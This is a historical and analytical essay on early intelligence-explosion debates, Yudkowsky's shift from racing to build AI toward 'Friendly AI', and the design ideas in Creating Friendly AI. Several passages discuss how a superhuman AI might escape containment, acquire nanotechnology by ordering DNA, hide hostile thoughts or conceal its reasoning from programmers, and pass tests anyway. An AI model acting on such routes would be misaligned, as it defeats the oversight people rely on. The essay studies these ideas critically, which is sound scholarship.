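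Vinge joined the discussion on 16 September. For planning purposes, he separated three cases: no Singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He did not define the two takeoffs there, but he did in notes he wrote in 2003, which appear with a reprint of his essay in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013). A hard takeoff would take a few hundred hours, and a soft one would take decades, perhaps more than a century. He thought that a soft takeoff would allow planning and careful experiment, that a hard one would be very difficult to plan for, and that the most nightmarish kind of hard takeoff might come out of an arms race between two countries.

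Vinge called it foolish to bet, but on the list he ranked a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution" as the likeliest outcome, meaning that superhuman intelligence would arise from a great many small processes spread across a network. Drexler could not have sealed off such a machine, because it would have no single location. Vinge's second choice was nearly the opposite of his first. He thought there might be no Singularity at all, because people might never learn to manage software that complex. He gave no probabilities, so he could have put even the likeliest outcome at well under even odds. By 2003 he considered software complexity the strongest argument against a Singularity.

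The economist Robin Hanson asked why anyone should expect the hard version. He read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up as the processors that do the thinking get faster, and raised two objections. Over the hundred thousand years up to about a century earlier, progress had become much faster even though the processors, human brains, ran at the same speed. Since then, computers had become enormously faster, but the rate of progress had not increased much.

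Finney replied that many things affect progress, so faster processors could still make a difference. He added that the effect might have a threshold, since computers were still too small a part of the world's total thinking power to matter much. Within a few decades they would dominate it, he argued, and if their methods were as good as people's, problem-solving ability might grow millions of times over. Hanson answered that even if total computing power was what counted, it would double perhaps every two years at its existing pace, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge.

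Hanson's history refutes a simple link between processor speed and growth. That history does not rule out Finney's threshold, but because he did not say where it lay, nothing observed in 1998 could count against it. Hanson's two-year doubling depends on the pace staying the same when computers do the research, which believers in an explosion deny.

Finney and Hanson also disagreed about how quickly new ideas could be put to use. Finney suggested that ideas might leave the laboratory far faster than society could absorb them, and that people who pushed ahead might pull away from those who held back. Hanson thought people had long had more ideas than they could put into practice, so faster thinking would not remove the main limit on growth. If he was right, a superhuman machine could still think dangerous thoughts quickly, but the world around it would change more slowly than the machine did.

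Hanson gave up on getting a precise claim from Vinge after the 16 September post. He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans, and that Vinge held dramatic opinions about the timing that he was unwilling to defend. That is a little harsh, since Vinge had presented his scenarios as speculation, but the posts contain no argument for a hard takeoff.

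Two days later Hanson discussed Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Staring Into the Singularity*, which had the closest thing to a coherent argument he had seen. In Yudkowsky's example, each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last, as in the toy model that Ord takes from Solomonoff. Hanson asked whose thinking was supposed to drive the doublings. For most of history the population grew greatly while hardware did not improve at all, and hardware's doubling time had not tracked the tripling of the population since 1930. If only the work of hardware researchers counted, doublings should have sped up in proportion to the number of researchers over the past half century, and he believed they had not. He also did not think that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

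The same objection applies to Solomonoff's second equation, where the pace of improvement is proportional to the number of researchers. But Hanson was relying on general impressions, and he asked whether anyone on the list had figures.

Damien Sullivan, another member, objected that engineers already used each generation of chips to help design the next, so the loop that was supposed to start the explosion had been running for years. He could see why better computers would take over more of the work, but he wrote "I don't see why" about the claim that this would be explosive rather than exponential.

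Yudkowsky wrote two of the selected posts. One is a parody of the debate in the style of the King James Bible, in which each man sees the Singularity in terms of his own profession. The mathematician sees models break down, and the economist sees rapid but knowable growth. Yudkowsky, who calls himself a cognitive engineer, sees intelligence as "the breaker of rules". He included himself among those who trusted their own field too much.

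His other post answered Hanson. He conceded that the doubling story was an illustration, not a technical argument, and was not plausible as an actual scenario. He still considered it pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. His main reply was that once technology can enhance intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already been made, and this kind of positive feedback "vastly speeds things up".

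That does not answer Sullivan, because the growth equation contains this feedback even at p = 0.5, where the doublings get longer. Yudkowsky needed to show that the feedback was strong enough to make the doublings get shorter. He referred Hanson to a longer analysis he had posted elsewhere on the list, and admitted that he had only a good amateur's grasp of nanotechnology and quantum computing. He relied on Drexler's assurance that very fast machinery was possible.

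He was more confident about his own field. Given computing power equal to a human brain and the help of "a Manhattan Project", he thought he could build an intelligence with superhuman scientific and technological abilities within five years. The Singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. People would have some time to examine what the machine was doing if this took a year, but almost none if it took an hour. He did not mention what the machine's goals would be in either post.

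## 1996–2000: Yudkowsky and the founding of the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky left the machine's goals out of his 1998 posts because he expected a superhuman mind to find the right morality for itself, and he wanted such a mind to exist as soon as possible. Less than two years later, he helped found the Singularity Institute, whose declared purpose was to create a friendly one.

### Getting there as fast as possible

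At 17, Yudkowsky announced two of his web pages in an email, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996). He described the first page as an attempt to drive home how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be. The page explained why discussing life after the Singularity was futile, and it offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The second page proposed ways to enhance human intelligence with existing technology, so he was not yet treating AI as the only route.

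If people cannot foresee what a superior mind will think, they cannot usefully instruct it, and they can mainly influence when it arrives. That unpredictability is no reason to expect a good outcome, so to want the Singularity quickly, Yudkowsky also had to believe that a more intelligent mind would behave at least as well as people do. He later recalled that this had seemed obvious, because he had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics and because nobody can explain the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee.

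Yudkowsky gave a date in *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, an email from the same month. He put the human brain at 10^17 operations per second and the computers of 1996 at 10^12. Computers would need about 17 doublings to close that gap, which would take 25 years at eighteen months each. Machines would then take over the research, and each doubling would take half as long as the one before, so computing power would reach infinity in three more years, around 2025. Yudkowsky conceded in the same email that the arguments were "actually totally implausible". They concern only hardware, and a computer as powerful as a brain would still need the right software to be intelligent.

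*Coding a Transhuman AI* was Yudkowsky's attempt to work out how to write one. According to the September 1998 announcement *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, the design had modules for particular domains, a world model that joined them, and methods of self-enhancement. Yudkowsky credited the philosopher Max More, a leading Extropian, with provoking him to write it by challenging his claim that human-level AI implies superhuman AI. Goals came up in at least three sections, "Causality and goals", "Interim Goal Systems" and "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws". He advised designers not to impose any fixed goals on the machine.

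### Bostrom asks for moral drives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom questioned this advice on the Extropians list in December 1998, and Yudkowsky (1998) answered at length. The dispute began when Yudkowsky wrote that if an action really was the moral one, people could rely on superhuman minds to be bound by the same reasoning. If morality did not bind such minds, people had "a REAL problem", but he saw no way of finding out "short of trying it".

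Bostrom replied that some very intelligent people are also very wicked. He thought a sufficiently intelligent mind might well recognise good and bad, but its altruism would determine whether it acted on that knowledge. He wanted designers to build in strong moral drives, linked to a moral system that placed great value on human survival, and to take as many precautions before launch as time allowed.

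Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that designers might choose the wrong values, or two values that conflicted, and the AI might resolve the conflict by removing whatever caused it. He challenged Bostrom to define "human". If the definition were too rigid, a machine that valued human survival might keep people alive for billions of years while forbidding them to upload their minds into computers or even to relieve their boredom. He also thought any error in the starting values would either cancel out or grow, and that if it grew, nobody could predict where the machine would end up.

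He wanted designers to program the AI to seek correct answers rather than a particular set of answers. He gave built-in constraints a 1 percent chance of leading to paradise when the alternative was extermination. If people also had to impose such constraints on themselves, he put the chance a hundred times lower. He even rejected the goal of ensuring that the machines would be kind to humans, calling it immoral.

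Several of these objections later became standard reasons for treating friendliness as a hard problem, though in 1998 Yudkowsky took them as reasons not to attempt it. They show that Bostrom's proposal is dangerous, but they favour the alternative, a machine that seeks correct moral answers, only if it is safer. Such a machine needs a standard of correctness, and unless there are moral facts that any good reasoner will discover, its designers have left its goals to chance. Bostrom's point about motivation holds even if moral facts exist, because a machine could discover them and be indifferent to them. Yudkowsky offered little on this point beyond the hope that the machine would converge on the right answers.

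He was just as firm about delay, writing that circumstances might change how much harm a delay did but never whether it did harm. He asked whether it could ever be better to be stupid than smart with the world at stake. In asking this, he assumed that the added intelligence would work for the people at risk, an assumption Bostrom had just disputed.

Ten years later, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky reconstructed another of his early arguments. It held that if moral value exists, a superintelligence will probably discover it. If no moral value exists, a world in which the machine kills everyone is worth no less than the present one. Either way, nobody loses by building the machine. The argument leaves out the possibility that human lives have value because people care about them, and that this fact would not move every intelligent mind. In that case, a machine could destroy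 everything people value without making any mistake in its reasoning.

### Outrunning nanotechnology

By the end of the decade, Yudkowsky had a second reason for haste. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) argued that somebody had to create a superhuman mind before nanotechnology destroyed humanity. In 1996 he had expected the reverse order, writing that the era of merely human intelligence would be long gone before nanotechnology became familiar. He was therefore enthusiastic about speed before he feared nanotechnology, but that fear made moving fast seem like the cautious choice.

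Yudkowsky compared technologies by asking when each would arrive at the current rate of progress if no Singularity came first. He guessed 2020 for AI. He had first put the midpoint for nanotechnology at 2012, with a 95 percent chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020, but moved it to 2010 or earlier because of reported breakthroughs and large new investments. On these estimates, AI would arrive ten years after nanotechnology unless someone sped it up. He set 2010 as the target for a seed AI and thought 2005 would be better.

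He feared war more than an accident. He expected powerful organisations to develop military nanotechnology as fast as they could, keep others from getting it, and use their lead for blackmail or attack. He argued that nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that made nuclear war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack them. But he admitted that he found the descent into chaos hard to visualise and could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or how long each would take, although his deadline depended on those stages. Nobody had built such weapons by 2020, the end of the range to which he had assigned a 95 percent probability.

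Yudkowsky chose AI because he thought it was comparatively easy to invest in and accelerate. He expected uploading around 2040, too late to win the race. Some people preferred uploading because a mind that began as a human might turn out kinder than one that began as a program. He doubted that the origin mattered, but said that even someone who disagreed should not sabotage AI, because infighting would delay both technologies and make war more likely. He thought people were in no position "to be picky, at all" about the kind of Singularity they got.

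That conclusion depends heavily on his view of morality, as a short calculation shows. Let u be the chance that a hurried AI destroys humanity, v the chance that a carefully prepared one does, and n the chance that nanotechnology does so during the extra years of preparation. Haste gives people better odds of surviving when

1 − u > (1 − n)(1 − v)

If preparation makes no difference to how the machine behaves, u equals v, and haste is better for any n above zero unless the machine is certain to kill everyone. If n is 30 percent, a figure Yudkowsky used for nanotechnological war in a hypothetical example, and careful preparation reduces the risk from AI to 10 percent, waiting gives a 63 percent chance of survival. Haste is then better only if a hurried AI would go wrong less than 37 percent of the time. The danger from nanotechnology is therefore a decisive reason for haste only if preparation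 achieves little. In 1998 Yudkowsky had thought that building in values would make things worse, which would make haste better even if n were zero.

His plan included little about the machine's goals. The seed AI was to enhance itself to the level "where it can decide what to do next". His guide to the contents lists sections on technology, publicity, funding and fallback strategies, but none on what the machine's goals should be.

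One of Yudkowsky's fallback plans, which would have alarmed him a few years later, was to have a "brute-force" seed AI ready in case nanotechnology came first. The AI would run on the enormously powerful computers that nanotechnology would soon bring. His model was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. He estimated that Deep Blue examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two, which made up for its being about a billionth as smart. A seed AI might likewise reach human intelligence through search. Yudkowsky considered this the single most effective preparation for nanotechnology arriving first. But the plan would also have started an intelligence explosion under wartime pressure, from a program that relied on raw search, with very little time to check its goals.

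Yudkowsky saw government as another source of delay. He advised supporters to oppose AI regulations, or to evade them if they passed, and he considered moving the project to Australia or China. He thought it might be best if the Singularity could arrive without ever becoming a public policy issue.

### A small institute and a large plan

Yudkowsky did not think a small team could do the work in time. He wanted volunteers to develop the core of the AI as open-source software, as others had developed the Linux operating system. Businesses would then adopt it to make programming cheaper, and an industry would form around it and cover much of the cost. A non-profit institute would pay for the first prototype and for the final push to a seed AI.

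Yudkowsky guessed that the institute would need about $100,000 to start, and access to $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. At first it would employ one or two full-time developers. It would apply for foundation grants and look for rich supporters in Silicon Valley, since even charities that solicit small gifts tend to get 80 percent of their money from a few large donors. He was reluctant to found the institute himself because he thought he had the wrong personality for it and wanted to work on the AI.

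Yudkowsky found his supporters online. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, his Singularitarian mailing list opened in March 1999, and the first message on a second list, SL4, followed in February 2000. The name stood for "Shock Level Four". Yudkowsky graded audiences by the most advanced technology they were comfortable with, and the fourth level covered ideas like the Singularity. He advised writers not to present ideas more than two levels above their readers' own. SL4 members didn't need to take this care with each other, so they could start from premises that most people would have disputed.

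In May 2000 Yudkowsky published a new version of his design, *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*. "The theory of general intelligence has arrived," he wrote (Yudkowsky 2000), and he asked readers to tell their friends to tell their friends. He had hurried to finish this version for a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation of which he was a senior associate.

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, had met Yudkowsky on the Extropians list, and the Atkinses provided the early money. The institute could not accept donations until it received tax-exempt status in April 2001.

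Within weeks of the founding, Yudkowsky marked large parts of his plan as obsolete. He explained in a note that a better understanding of seed AI might make it possible to build one with fewer resources than he had thought. A private research team would develop it instead of an open-source project, and the AI industry might be unnecessary. The larger plan became a fallback in case the problem proved harder than expected.

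Foresight gave the new institute an audience and a model for dealing with danger. It had drawn up guidelines to help nanotechnology developers control self-replicating machines, which nobody could yet build. In June 2001 the Singularity Institute published its own *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, one day before version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI*. Voluntary rules like these suit a field that does not yet exist, because its future members have no products or profits to defend, but they bind only those who agree to them.

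### Did the institute begin by ignoring risk?

The Singularity Institute's stated purpose for the years 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines, which cites Form 990, the annual return that American charities file. This contradicts the part of common accounts that says the institute turned to the risks of AI in 2005, after its founders had set it up to accelerate AI.

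The form is good evidence, but it doesn't show what the founders intended on the day they incorporated. Charities file the return after the year it covers, so the wording for 2000 may date from 2001, when Yudkowsky was already writing *Creating Friendly AI*. In January 2000, about seven months before the founding, he had published a plan whose theme was haste. Friendliness became part of the official aim sometime between that plan and the spring of 2001, but the surviving dates don't establish the month.

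The first half of the common account is largely right. The institute intended to create a self-improving AI, and to do so sooner than one would otherwise exist. In July 2001 it launched Flare, a programming language that Yudkowsky had planned as a step towards the seed AI, and it cancelled the project in 2003. The institute was trying to accelerate AI and make it friendly at the same time, and its founders saw no conflict between these aims. If the first superhuman machine decides the future, the people most worried about its goals have a reason to build it before anyone else does.

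In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. That December it began a fundraising drive in which the investor Peter Thiel matched donations up to $100,000, and Thiel remained an important funder until 2015. Yudkowsky also wrote two chapters in 2005 for a book on global catastrophic risks. The institute's official mission stayed the same during this period, though a reader who first encountered it after the move could easily have mistaken its new prominence for a change of purpose. In 2007 the institute rewrote the mission as developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI and building a research community around the subject.

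Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of essays he published in 2008. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he warned that people who had been present had already corrected his recollections once, and that he was unsure of the order of events or even the year. He traced the decisive change to grasping the general idea of an optimisation process, meaning anything that steers the world towards some outcomes and away from others, as evolution does without any morality. Once he thought of intelligence as a powerful form of steering, he had no reason to expect it to aim for good outcomes unaided.

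*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a later and more practical change. Yudkowsky recalls understanding, late in 2002, that he could do everything he was supposed to and nature could still kill him. He writes that he had failed to update his plans for six years and now had to stop and say "I'm not ready." Those six years go back to 1996 and the call to reach the Singularity as fast as possible.

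The documents of the time support the general direction of this story. The email to Bostrom shows that Yudkowsky held the view he later called folly, and the publications of 2001 show that he had by then accepted the need for designed goals. They give less support to a single dramatic turn, since he seems to have added friendliness to his project first and only later concluded that he didn't know how to carry the project out. He still felt the pressure of a race in December 2002, about when he remembered deciding to stop. In a message from that month, quoted by a commenter on the 2008 essay, he wrote that he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence if anyone would spend at least $100 million a year on it, but he thought too few people were paying attention to fund it, and "Moore's Law goes on ticking".

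Yudkowsky now calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". On the same web page he argues that a mind able to modify itself precisely will tend to keep its original motives, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. This reverses his position in the dispute with Bostrom. In 1998 he had hoped that a self-improving machine would correct its designers' moral errors, but a machine that keeps its original goals would keep those errors too.

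### Why these people framed the problem this way

Some scholars explain the framing by its origins in transhumanism, a movement that wants people to use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued in 2024 that the pursuit of human-level AI grew out of overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, with roots in eugenics. In 2021, Apolline Taillandier traced a shift among transhumanists from hopes of boundless expansion to fear of extinction.

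Two of the Singularity Institute's three founders met on the Extropians list, and Yudkowsky signed his May 2000 announcement as a member of the Extropy Institute. In his plan, he wanted writers to make readers feel "the holiness of creating a new mind unmarred by hate". He treated the Singularity as a quest, and thought that running the world's factories mattered only if somebody was trying to create an AI. People with these hopes were unlikely to consider not building one. When they began to worry about AI, they asked which one should be built first and what goals it should have.

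The transhumanist movement does not explain the whole argument. Good reached its main conclusion in 1959, before the movement was organised, when he wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Wiener and Minsky, who also wrote outside the movement, warned about machines with the wrong purposes. Transhumanists tended to share an interest in the intelligence explosion but disagreed about it. Max More challenged the step from human-level to superhuman AI, and Hanson and Sullivan attacked the claim that progress would accelerate without limit. Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, argued for built-in morality.

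Another explanation is that the founders were outsiders with little money and no machine to test, so they had to reason from theory. In June 1999 a reader of *Coding a Transhuman AI* asked whether Yudkowsky had started trying to build it. In *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, Yudkowsky (1999) replied that he had been thinking about that a lot, but first had to make sure there would be an internet that could run it and programmers who could code it. He also did not look to university researchers for correction. In his plan he wrote that the ideologies of the 1950s still crippled academic AI, and he doubted that telling its researchers about the project would be worth the controversy.

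Yudkowsky regarded Eurisko as the only relevant working program and the one real attempt at an artificial mind. He found it "oddly comforting" that there was no long history of failure to contend with. A sceptic would draw the opposite lesson, because Eurisko could change its own rules of thumb but did not keep improving, which was discouraging for anyone who expected a seed AI to do so.

The idea of an intelligence explosion also had a practical attraction for people with few resources. A handful of people could decide the future if a small program could improve itself into a superintelligence, but not if progress needed a whole industry. Yudkowsky lowered his estimate of what a seed AI required at about the time he found out what his institute could afford. He gave a new design as his reason, and he had published that design in May, before the institute existed, so the timing is less suspicious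 than it looks.

Nobody in 2000 had a machine close to human ability, so the institute was not unusual in having no system to test. Turing, Wiener and Good had also reasoned from theory, though they held established positions. The institute's isolation may have mattered more than its lack of a system. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) offered a "series of educated guesses" to readers who already knew the issues well enough to have taken a position or consciously declined to. Such readers could correct a bad inference but were less likely to question his premises. In a 2024 study of the culture of AI safety, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described a community whose forums, forecasts, research and prizes reinforce one another. The SL4 mailing list was an early forum of that kind, but the study covers a much later field with far more money, so it is only indirect evidence about the list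 in 2000.

The remaining explanation is that the argument itself persuaded them. The best evidence is that Yudkowsky changed his mind about goals while much else stayed the same. In December 1998 he thought it wrong to make sure that a superintelligence would be kind to people. By June 2001 he had written a long technical case for making it friendly. He was a transhumanist with no machine and little money on both dates, so neither his movement nor his lack of money explains the reversal. Bostrom had put the missing premise to him directly, and accepting it meant giving up a position he had defended in public for years.

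Yudkowsky never put the explosion to such a test. He took it for granted both before and after he began to worry about goals. He called his own doubling argument implausible in 1996 and admitted to Hanson in 1998 that it was only an illustration, but he did not become less confident in the conclusion. It is harder to rule out that a sympathetic audience and the appeal of a plan that a few people could carry out influenced this part of the framing.

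## 2001: the case in Creating Friendly AI for solving friendliness first

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that people should prepare for an intelligence explosion even without proof that one would happen. He treated friendliness as an engineering problem, and engineers have to plan for conditions that may never occur. He also believed the explosion was coming, and much of the book's urgency depends on that belief.

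The book was one of several texts the Singularity Institute published in 2001. *General Intelligence and Seed AI* presented the theory of how a self-improving AI would think. The institute's guidelines gave developers recommendations, including features they might need to build in early so that later safeguards would fit. *What is Friendly AI?*, a short introduction, appeared on the futurist Ray Kurzweil's website in May 2001 and contrasted friendly AI with the hostile machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*.

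### Caution in forecasting and in design

Yudkowsky thought that an assumption that is cautious when forecasting AI may not be cautious when designing it. A forecaster who expects slow progress and weak machines is being careful, but a designer who relies on those expectations will be unprepared if progress is fast or the machines are powerful. The same difference arises in planning a toll bridge. When estimating revenue, it is cautious to assume that half as many people as expected will cross, but when deciding how strong to make the bridge, it is cautious to assume ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks.

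Yudkowsky also argued that designers should weigh how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A faulty AI that controls traffic endangers a few million people, while a superhuman one could affect billions. On a strict count of lives, a 0.1 percent chance of the superhuman case matters about as much as the certainty of the traffic case, since 0.1 percent of six billion is six million. He used this arithmetic to support the point but did not want to apply it strictly.

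For a self-improving AI, the two kinds of caution lead to opposite assumptions:

| Subject | Cautious for a forecaster | Cautious for a designer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Slow, and dependent on human help or work in the real world | Fast and self-directed, with no human input during the changes |
| Starting point | Near-human intelligence | A self-modifying program without general intelligence |
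| Takeoff | Months or years | Hours or weeks |
| Changes that friendliness must survive | Minor | Drastic |
| Balance of power | The AI must cooperate with people to survive | The AI has its own nanotechnology and needs nobody |
| Mistakes | Someone can pull the plug on the first version | The first version to pass human level must contain no unrecoverable error |

If an AI changes itself too fast for people to follow, they cannot guide it while it changes, and it may not have time to learn from events in the world. It must therefore already have whatever it needs to stay friendly.

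The assumption about the starting point makes the task harder still, because a program could take off before it understood anything its designers had tried to teach it. Yudkowsky admitted that his rule had a limit. If a program was stupid enough when it took off, he was not sure that any amount of training or programming would create something that lasted once it became superhuman.

If takeoff lasts only hours or weeks, people will have no time to study one generation of the AI and repair the next. The AI will also replace most of its own design, its picture of the world and perhaps its philosophy in one continuous process. A safeguard that depends on the early AI's concepts, such as a crude notion of what counts as a person, may fail because the later AI no longer has those concepts.

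The assumption about power also led Yudkowsky to tell designers not to count on bargaining. Even selfish people usually have to trade and keep agreements because they need one another, but a machine that can manufacture whatever it wants has no such need. He thought a superhuman machine could get nanotechnology quickly by working out how proteins fold, ordering DNA from one commercial laboratory and having another turn it into protein. Software has since become very good at predicting how natural proteins fold without bringing that kind of nanotechnology within reach, though Yudkowsky was thinking of a superhuman designer, not a prediction program.

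Yudkowsky thought that programmers would almost certainly make errors, so he required only that none be beyond recovery, which is less strict than the slogan "Get it right the first time" suggests. A wrong belief about what people want is acceptable if the AI will notice and fix it later, but a flaw that stops the AI from wanting to fix anything is not. People can no longer help after that point, so the AI itself has to be able to make the repairs.

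Creating Friendly AI lists further design assumptions: the hardware may be faulty, programmers may make basic philosophical errors, an AI could probably hide hostile thoughts if it tried, and in a world with millions of AIs, a single unfriendly one could do severe damage. Yudkowsky wanted designers to "oversolve" the problem by a wide margin, because unexpected difficulties would probably defeat anyone who expected to succeed only narrowly.

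The bridge example is persuasive partly because loads differ only in weight, so a bridge that holds a tank will also hold a minivan. A safeguard designed for a powerful AI may not suit a weak one. The designer of a machine that nobody can restrain will want it to judge for itself when its programmers are wrong, but the same independence might be a fault in a weak machine that people can easily restrain. Yudkowsky answered that a young AI should defer to its programmers because they really would know better, but this is an extra requirement that does not come from designing for the powerful machine.

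### What remains without the prediction

Yudkowsky pictured an "ultrarapid takeoff" because he thought it was "actually the most likely scenario", not just the worst case. In his default picture, a single seed AI improves itself into a superintelligence and reaches nanotechnology by the quickest physical route. It then has nearly absolute power over the world, whether or not it chooses to use that power. He hoped it would be what he called a Transition Guide, which would develop dangerous technologies safely and see humanity through the Singularity.

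Yudkowsky expected an AI to improve quickly because it could redesign itself, because people or the AI could add hardware, and because transistors switch much faster than neurons. He referred readers to *General Intelligence and Seed AI* for the details. These are good reasons to think a machine could eventually go far beyond people, but they do not show that each improvement would make the next come sooner, which Hanson and Sullivan had questioned in 1998.

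Suppose the chance of a hard takeoff is only 1 percent. If a takeoff would certainly be fatal without preparation, and preparation halved that danger, preparing would lower the chance of human extinction by half a percentage point. Most people would think that worth considerable effort. Yudkowsky also thought the effort would be small, because he expected even a hurried project to spend at most a tenth as many programmer hours on friendliness as on the rest of the AI. If he was right, the case for including friendliness in any serious seed AI holds even if an intelligence explosion is unlikely.

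The bridge rule does not justify planning for a danger however unlikely it is, since no engineer designs a road bridge to carry a landing airliner. Someone has to judge on other grounds that the danger is likely enough to plan for. The rule also gives no reason to start at once, to put AI ahead of other dangers, or to build a seed AI before somebody else does. Yudkowsky needed a forecast to support those conclusions. With a slow takeoff, designers would still want a friendly machine, but they would have time to learn what friendliness requires from early machines that got it slightly wrong.

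### Walls, ignorance and lies

A safeguard that works on a weak machine can fail once the machine becomes stronger. Yudkowsky therefore refused to rely on containing the machine, limiting its intelligence or giving it false beliefs, all of which he thought would fail in the long run.

Yudkowsky agreed with Vinge about containment, and he thought humanity might lose even before an AI escaped. He wrote that an unfriendly superhuman AI would probably mean a total loss for humanity even if it sat in a locked basement with no internet connection and only a text terminal. He left the argument for this to his writings on the Singularity. The later role-played tests of containment pitted people against people, so they are weak evidence about a superhuman machine. Still, doubt about containment, even without proof that it will always fail, can be reason enough not to build an AI whose good behavior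 depends on it.

Limited intelligence is obviously a temporary safeguard in a machine built to become more intelligent. A safeguard that relies on the machine's false beliefs can also fail, though less obviously. If programmers falsely told an AI that they could watch its every thought, and it behaved well for that reason, it would lose that reason once it discovered the truth. It would also have grounds to distrust other things they had told it, including true statements about what is good for people. Yudkowsky therefore insisted that programmers be honest with the AI.

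Yudkowsky made a similar objection to fixed rules in the program, such as Asimov's laws. He argued that an AI that can rewrite itself will eventually examine each line of its code and decide whether to keep it. In his example, a programmer who wrote a craving for ice cream into such an AI would achieve no more than one who typed "I think you should have a craving for ice cream." Either way, the AI would learn what the programmer wanted and then decide whether the wish made sense. A programmer could add an inhibition to protect the rule and another to protect the inhibition, but every increase in the AI's understanding would then become a threat. Yudkowsky called this the "Adversarial Swamp".

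Yudkowsky's objection to coded rules applies to machines that understand and control their own code. It is much weaker for programs that can do neither, and he allowed simple coded safeguards at that stage.

Yudkowsky also thought that people feared the wrong thing. Human selfishness and the urge to rebel are complicated products of evolution, and he did not expect them to appear in a program by accident. A machine without resentment would not need restraints to hold it back. But kindness also depends on machinery that evolution built, so designers should not expect it to appear if they leave it out. Step 4 of the argument, that good goals do not come by default, therefore follows without assuming that the machine is malicious.

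In old stories about wishes, a resentful genie maliciously interprets the wish to suit itself, while a golem misunderstands and digs a ditch ten miles long because it does not know when to stop. Yudkowsky also considered an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turns the solar system into a computer to do it. He noticed that everyone who hears this example immediately knows the result is bad. The AI lacks that understanding, so the designer's task is to give it that understanding rather than write a longer wish.

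Yudkowsky wanted the AI to form the same wishes as an idealised, altruistic person would, for the same reasons. He argued that such an AI could avoid misreading those wishes because minds do not misread their own. Someone who decides to cross the street does not worry that they have accidentally decided to pave it over. This example shows that a mind can act sensibly on a wish it has formed itself, but it gives no method for getting another mind to form that wish.

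### A machine that wants to correct itself

Yudkowsky's method began with a goal system whose only final goal is friendliness. Everything else the AI does is a means to that goal. The AI improves itself because a more capable friendly AI could help people more, and it values curiosity because curiosity tends to be useful. It has no reason to carry out a self-improvement that would make it less friendly.

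People often asked Yudkowsky whether a means might take over and become an end. He replied that a builder who needs one more block for the top of a tower does not take it from the bottom, because the block matters only for the sake of the tower. An AI that chose every action by its expected effect on the final goal would avoid the mistake for the same reason, if the program worked as he specified. A system that learned its habits by trial and error might not separate means from ends so cleanly.

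*Creating Friendly AI* divides the rest of the problem into three parts. Friendship content is what the AI needs to make a particular decision correctly. Friendship acquisition is its ability to learn more of this content. Friendship structure is what makes it want to learn it.

His example of an imaginary planet where people quarrel over which side of the road to drive on shows how content, acquisition and structure fit together. Both factions want fewer accidents, but one believes driving on the left is safer and the other believes driving on the right is. Suppose programmers from the first faction build an AI to direct traffic and tell it to use the left. This instruction is content, and it may be wrong. With good acquisition, the AI can discover from the accident figures that the right is safer. With good structure, it treats the instruction as evidence of what the programmers were trying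 to achieve, so its goals lead it to check the figures and revise its view.

Yudkowsky thought acquisition was probably the hardest part in absolute terms. But he reasoned that anyone who could build an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous would already have solved the general problem of learning. Structure was the part that AI research would not solve for other reasons, so he spent most of his effort there. His proposal had three main elements:

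- **External reference semantics:** the AI treats its stated goals as an uncertain description of something outside itself. What the programmers tell it is evidence about that thing, so a correction from them improves the description and does not threaten the goal.
- **Shaper/anchor semantics:** the AI looks for the considerations that lead people to prefer one moral view to another, such as consistency and a dislike of bias. When programmers feel sure that something is wrong but cannot fully explain why, the AI marks the judgement and searches for the missing reasons.
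- **Causal validity semantics:** the AI can ask whether the process that made it was sound. Even its goal system may contain a mistake, and a line of code shows only that a programmer once thought the line was a good idea.

Together these would let an AI accept, and even help design, safeguards against itself. Yudkowsky considered an AI that might later want to hide its thoughts from its programmers. Hiding them could be right if the programmers were about to ruin the AI by mistake, but a malfunction is more likely to be what makes the AI want to hide them. For illustration, suppose that a young AI wants to hide its thoughts because of a malfunction in 2 percent of cases and for a good reason in 0.1 percent. If the AI knows only that its future self will want to hide its thoughts, the odds are 20 to 1 that a malfunction will be the cause. It can therefore agree now to keep a log of its thoughts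 that it cannot alter later.

This is a clever answer to why a machine would let people correct it. But it works only if the AI is already friendly when it accepts the safeguard and believes that its programmers have better judgment than it does. Yudkowsky expected that to be true only while the AI was young. He also proposed "wisdom tournaments", in which a simulated version of the AI would have to make good decisions despite false information, deliberate faults in its code and having half its brain shut down. Such tests could expose fragile values, but an AI that knew how to hide its thoughts might pass them anyway.

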